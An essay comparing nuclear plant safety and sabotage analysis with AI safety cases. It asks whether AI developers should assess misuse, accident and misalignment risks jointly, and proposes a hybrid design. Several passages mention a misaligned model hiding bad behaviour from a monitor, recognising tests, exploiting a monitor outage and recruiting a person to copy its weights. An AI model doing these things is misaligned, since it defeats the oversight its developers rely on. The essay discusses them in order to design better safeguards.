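Nuclear plants use one form of joint analysis to decide which equipment to protect from sabotage. Safety specialists first work out which combinations of failures could release radioactive material. Security specialists then use that list to define "vital areas" and protect them with extra detection, access control and barriers that slow intruders. They design the protection against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers the plant must be able to resist.

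Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, so it overheats only if both fail. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing when needed and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. That figure doesn't apply to a saboteur, who would try to destroy both. But the safety analysis is still useful to the guards, because it shows that protecting one pump is enough to keep the reactor cool.

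The pump example shows that accidents and sabotage can share one analysis of what has to go wrong, but each needs its own estimate of how likely that is.

The NRC also brought a security device into a safety calculation when it studied locked doors in 1995. It estimated three chances:

- The card-reader system fails during an accident: 1%, based on one failure in 138 incidents in which fire-protection systems had switched on.
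- No key or other override works: 1%.
- The operator can't force the doors open in time: up to 12%, assuming three doors and between 5 and 23 minutes for most attempts.

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 83,000 that locked doors would stop an operator from acting in time. The NRC gave the issue low priority because changing the doors and procedures would have cost about $1.1 million per plant and added very little safety.

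The calculation assumes that the three failures are independent. If the steam that ruined the card-reader also disabled the override, the probability would be 100 times as high, or about 1 in 830. The NRC's conclusion would still hold, because it also tested a probability of 1 in 100 and found that the added risk of core damage was below its usual threshold for requiring changes. The study therefore supports joint analysis by showing that one suspected conflict didn't justify an expensive remedy.

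There is less evidence for broader joint methods. The IAEA's advisers report some use of safety techniques to assess security, but say an integrated approach needs more work.

### The case for analysing causes together

People need the same protection from a harm whatever causes it. The IAEA's 2010 report presumes that the acceptable risk is the same for accidents and attacks. An AI developer could likewise set one limit on the risk of a blackout, whatever its cause. Separate teams might otherwise set different limits without noticing. An analyst can estimate once how many people a week-long blackout would kill, but must investigate separately how an extortionist or a misaligned agent could cause one.

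Many safeguards also protect against more than one cause. A reactor's containment building holds in radioactive material after an accident and shields the reactor from attack. Safety rules require critical systems to keep working if one set of equipment fails, so a saboteur has to damage several targets. For AI, weight security and restricted permissions also protect against more than one cause. Separate teams can use the same safeguard and each test it for its own purpose, which is reasonable while the safeguard works. But if it fails, both teams lose it at once, and neither may have planned for that.

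A control aimed at one cause of harm can increase the risk from another. Suppose a monitor mistakenly flags the power-grid agent as hijacked and stops it on the hottest evening of the year. Unless an operator can take over quickly, the safeguard against attackers could cause a blackout. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra creates a mild version of this risk, since it sometimes stops legitimate work.

Training can create a less visible conflict. Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained on what its monitor detects may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. If a misuse team used a shared monitor's alerts to train a model to refuse criminals' requests, it might therefore make the monitor less useful to the misalignment team.

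These conflicts don't necessarily require a single combined analysis. The US nuclear rule addresses them by requiring a review of changes, and the NRC's study of doors suggests that some conflicts matter little. The review still needs people who understand both kinds of protection well enough to recognise a conflict.

Mixed causes, such as hijacked agents and planted aims, are harder to divide between teams. The IAEA's advisers point out that people may not know early in an emergency whether it is an accident or an attack, so responders have to be ready for both. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights. They would mainly combine the safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and leave open whether mixed cases need their own safeguards. Combining them may cover most of the danger, but a misuse team usually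 looks for people who set out to exploit a model, and might not think to look for someone the model had recruited.

### The case for keeping them apart

Engineers can often estimate how frequently equipment breaks, but an intelligent attacker chooses when and where to strike. One card-reader failure in 138 incidents is some evidence about the next accident, but almost none about what a saboteur who has studied the card-reader will do. The IAEA's 2010 report says that security specialists usually rely on fixed scenarios and expert judgement because probabilities are difficult to apply to attackers. If an analyst adds a measured failure rate to a guess at how often terrorists will attack, the total can look more precise than it is.

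This is the best reason for separate analysis, but it has limits. An analyst can assume that an attack will happen and estimate the chance that the defences stop it, without guessing how often people attack. The IAEA's advisers say that elements of probabilistic assessment are becoming useful in nuclear security. AI accidents also lack the stable failure record that engineers have for pumps, because a new model may make different mistakes from its predecessor. Misalignment can resemble either an accident or an attack. Unwanted behaviour learned in training might recur at a measurable rate, while a model that recognises tests could defeat measurement much as an attacker would.

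Expertise differs too. Nuclear security staff often come from the police or the armed forces, unlike most other plant staff. At an AI company, a biosecurity expert may know how a terrorist would approach a model but not how training could give it unwanted aims. Separate teams let each group work on what it knows. But security specialists at a nuclear plant can't identify vital equipment without help from safety specialists, so separate teams still have to share their results.

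Secrecy is a practical obstacle to analysing the causes together. Safety improves when plants tell one another about their mistakes, but details of a security weakness can help an attacker. Even a safety analysis can be dangerous to publish if it identifies an easy way to cause a serious release. Similarly, a full account of how an AI developer's monitor missed an agent's error would help other developers, but it could also help a criminal get past that monitor.

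Too much secrecy also does harm. The IAEA's advisers say that security staff share too little information, which leaves people with a poorer understanding of the threats and makes security less effective. A company can restrict the sensitive details and still tell everyone which safeguards the different analyses depend on.

The evidence for one cause may also be much stronger than the evidence for another, so in a merged analysis, impressive jailbreak results could distract from weak evidence about misalignment. Similarly, the history of nuclear security suggests that newer fields may get less attention if they have to compete with an established one inside a single team.

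Finally, people who work together can overlook the same things. For this reason, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the team that attacks a model's misuse safeguards separate from the people who develop them. A single team covering all the causes could lose some of that independence.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Accidents and sabotage at a nuclear power plant lead mainly to one kind of disaster, a release of radioactive material. An AI model could contribute to a pandemic, a blackout or a loss of control, which need different experts and share few physical barriers. A joint analysis of "AI harm" would therefore be too broad to be useful. A joint analysis of a single harm, such as a long blackout, is more realistic.

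A reactor also has no aims, so its operators don't have to ask whether it behaves well only during inspections or has read the plans for containing it. The closest nuclear equivalent to a misaligned model is a disloyal employee, and Shah and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted insider, an idea they borrow from computer security. But unlike an employee, a model can run as thousands of copies, and its developer can train a new one every few months.

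Governments play a larger part in nuclear security than in AI safety. The state usually defines the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to stop, using intelligence that plant operators don't have. It must also be ready to send police or soldiers if an attack exceeds that threat. The EU Code sets a minimum range of attackers that AI developers must consider when securing model weights, but developers largely choose their own misuse scenarios, so two developers could each analyse the causes together carefully and still assume very different criminals.

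AI systems also change faster than reactors. A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, so its operator can review each important modification. AI developers change their models, monitors and permissions constantly, so they would have to limit full reviews to the changes most likely to weaken a shared safeguard, and some mistakes would get through. Anthropic's contractor filters, for example, were missing because of a single setting, which a reviewer could easily have considered too minor to examine.

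### Three acceptable risks can make an unacceptable total

Suppose a company faces three independent dangers: a criminal's attack, an agent's error and a misaligned action. Each has a 10% chance of occurring in a given year, and any of them will do serious harm unless a monitor stops it. The monitor misses 10% of dangerous events at random. The chance of harm from each cause is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% a year.

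Suppose a company has separate teams approve the risks from misuse, accident and misalignment, and each team accepts a risk of up to 2%. If each risk is 1% and the three are independent, every team approves, but the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. If the company should accept at most 2% overall, it has exceeded that limit even though every team followed its rule.

Now suppose the monitor works perfectly in most years but, one year in ten, fails completely for the whole year. Each team would still calculate a 1% risk, but in a year when the monitor fails, nothing stops any of the three dangers.

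| | Monitor misses 10% of events at random | Monitor fails completely one year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm from each cause | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one harm in a year | 2.97% | 2.71% |
| Chance of two or more harms in a year | 0.03% | 0.28% |

The chance of at least one harm falls slightly, because the harms now tend to happen in the same years. The chance of two or more rises more than ninefold, which matters if a second harm happens while the company and the emergency services are still dealing with the first. None of the three teams could detect these changes from its own figure.

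Whether failures share a cause also affects which remedy is worth choosing. A second monitor that fails one year in ten, independently of the first, would cut the chance of at least one harm from 2.71% to 0.27%. But it would not reduce that chance at all if the first monitor fails because of a setting that switches off both.

The example assumes that criminals attack at random, which makes the company's risk look lower. If criminals can tell when the monitor is down and someone always attacks then, the chance of at least one harm rises to 10%. A misaligned model that recognised the same opportunity would have the same effect. The accuracy of the total therefore depends on separate analysis of how attackers and models would behave.

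### One analysis of harm, separate arguments for each cause

A hybrid design would share the parts of the work that don't depend on the cause and separate the parts that do. For the agent that routes electricity, the main safeguard in such a design might be an independent check that can reject any of the agent's commands before they take effect.

| Part of the work | Shared or separate? | Example |
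|---|---|---|
| Harm, and what has to go wrong to cause it | Shared | A week-long blackout, and the commands that could produce one |
| Safeguards that several arguments rely on | Shared | The check, and anything that could disable it |
| Argument about misuse | Separate | Expert attackers can't get a harmful command past the check, even after many attempts |
| Argument about accidents | Separate | The check measures each line's temperature directly, so a missing repair record can't mislead it |
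| Argument about misalignment | Separate | A deliberately hostile agent can't alter the check or its sensors |
| Review of changes | Shared | If a monitor stops the agent, operators can route power by hand |
| Decision to accept the risk | Shared | One judgement of the risk of a blackout from all three causes |

This design keeps the main advantages of analysing the causes separately and together. The misuse team can keep the details of its attacks secret, and good jailbreak results can't make up for a weak argument about misalignment. But someone has to notice when the arguments about misuse, accident and misalignment all depend on the same check, because a single fault, such as a broken temperature sensor, could weaken all three at once.

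The final decision is the hardest step because nobody has reliable figures for how often criminals or misaligned models will attempt something catastrophic. Verbal ratings don't solve this. For example, there is no obvious way to add up Anthropic's August ratings of "low" for both weapons risk and misalignment risk. A developer could use ranges instead, or at least explain how many separate "low" risks it would accept. Any mistake in the shared list of harms would affect every team's analysis, so an outside reviewer should check that list first.

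### How close AI developers have come

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a safety case that does all of this, though several have proposed or used parts of it.

Shah and colleagues set out separate strategies for misuse and misalignment, with shared safeguards such as monitoring and access control. For misuse, they say a developer can make a safety case by arguing either that the model lacks the ability to cause harm or that its safeguards have withstood expert attack. They acknowledge that researchers still don't know how to turn the difficulty of an attack into an estimate of overall risk. A developer would need such an estimate to add the risk from misuse to the risk from other causes.

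Google puts all its risks through the same steps, from identifying them to deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But its acceptance tests for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment differ, and no step combines their results. The EU Code requires providers to judge the overall risk as well as each separate risk, so signatories already need some way to combine them.

Anthropic's recommendation for automated AI research is closer to the hybrid because it calls for arguments about outside users, insiders and models. It covers misuse and misalignment together without relying on the same evidence for both, but it doesn't cover honest errors.

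The nearest published example is OpenAI's 1 September account of Astra. It starts from one harm, severe damage from cyberattacks, and sets a different standard for each of two pathways to it. OpenAI says its safeguards against malicious users must "robustly prevent" the most dangerous uses. It wants to address misaligned actions first with a very well-aligned model, and then with safeguards that quickly detect and contain anything that goes wrong. OpenAI reached a single conclusion about whether the risk was low enough for release.

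That account is a short announcement, not a full safety case. In it, OpenAI doesn't estimate the combined risk, discuss whether one fault could disable the protections against both misuse and misalignment, or give accidents their own pathway. The safety documentation that OpenAI is preparing for its training runs would be a natural place to add all three.
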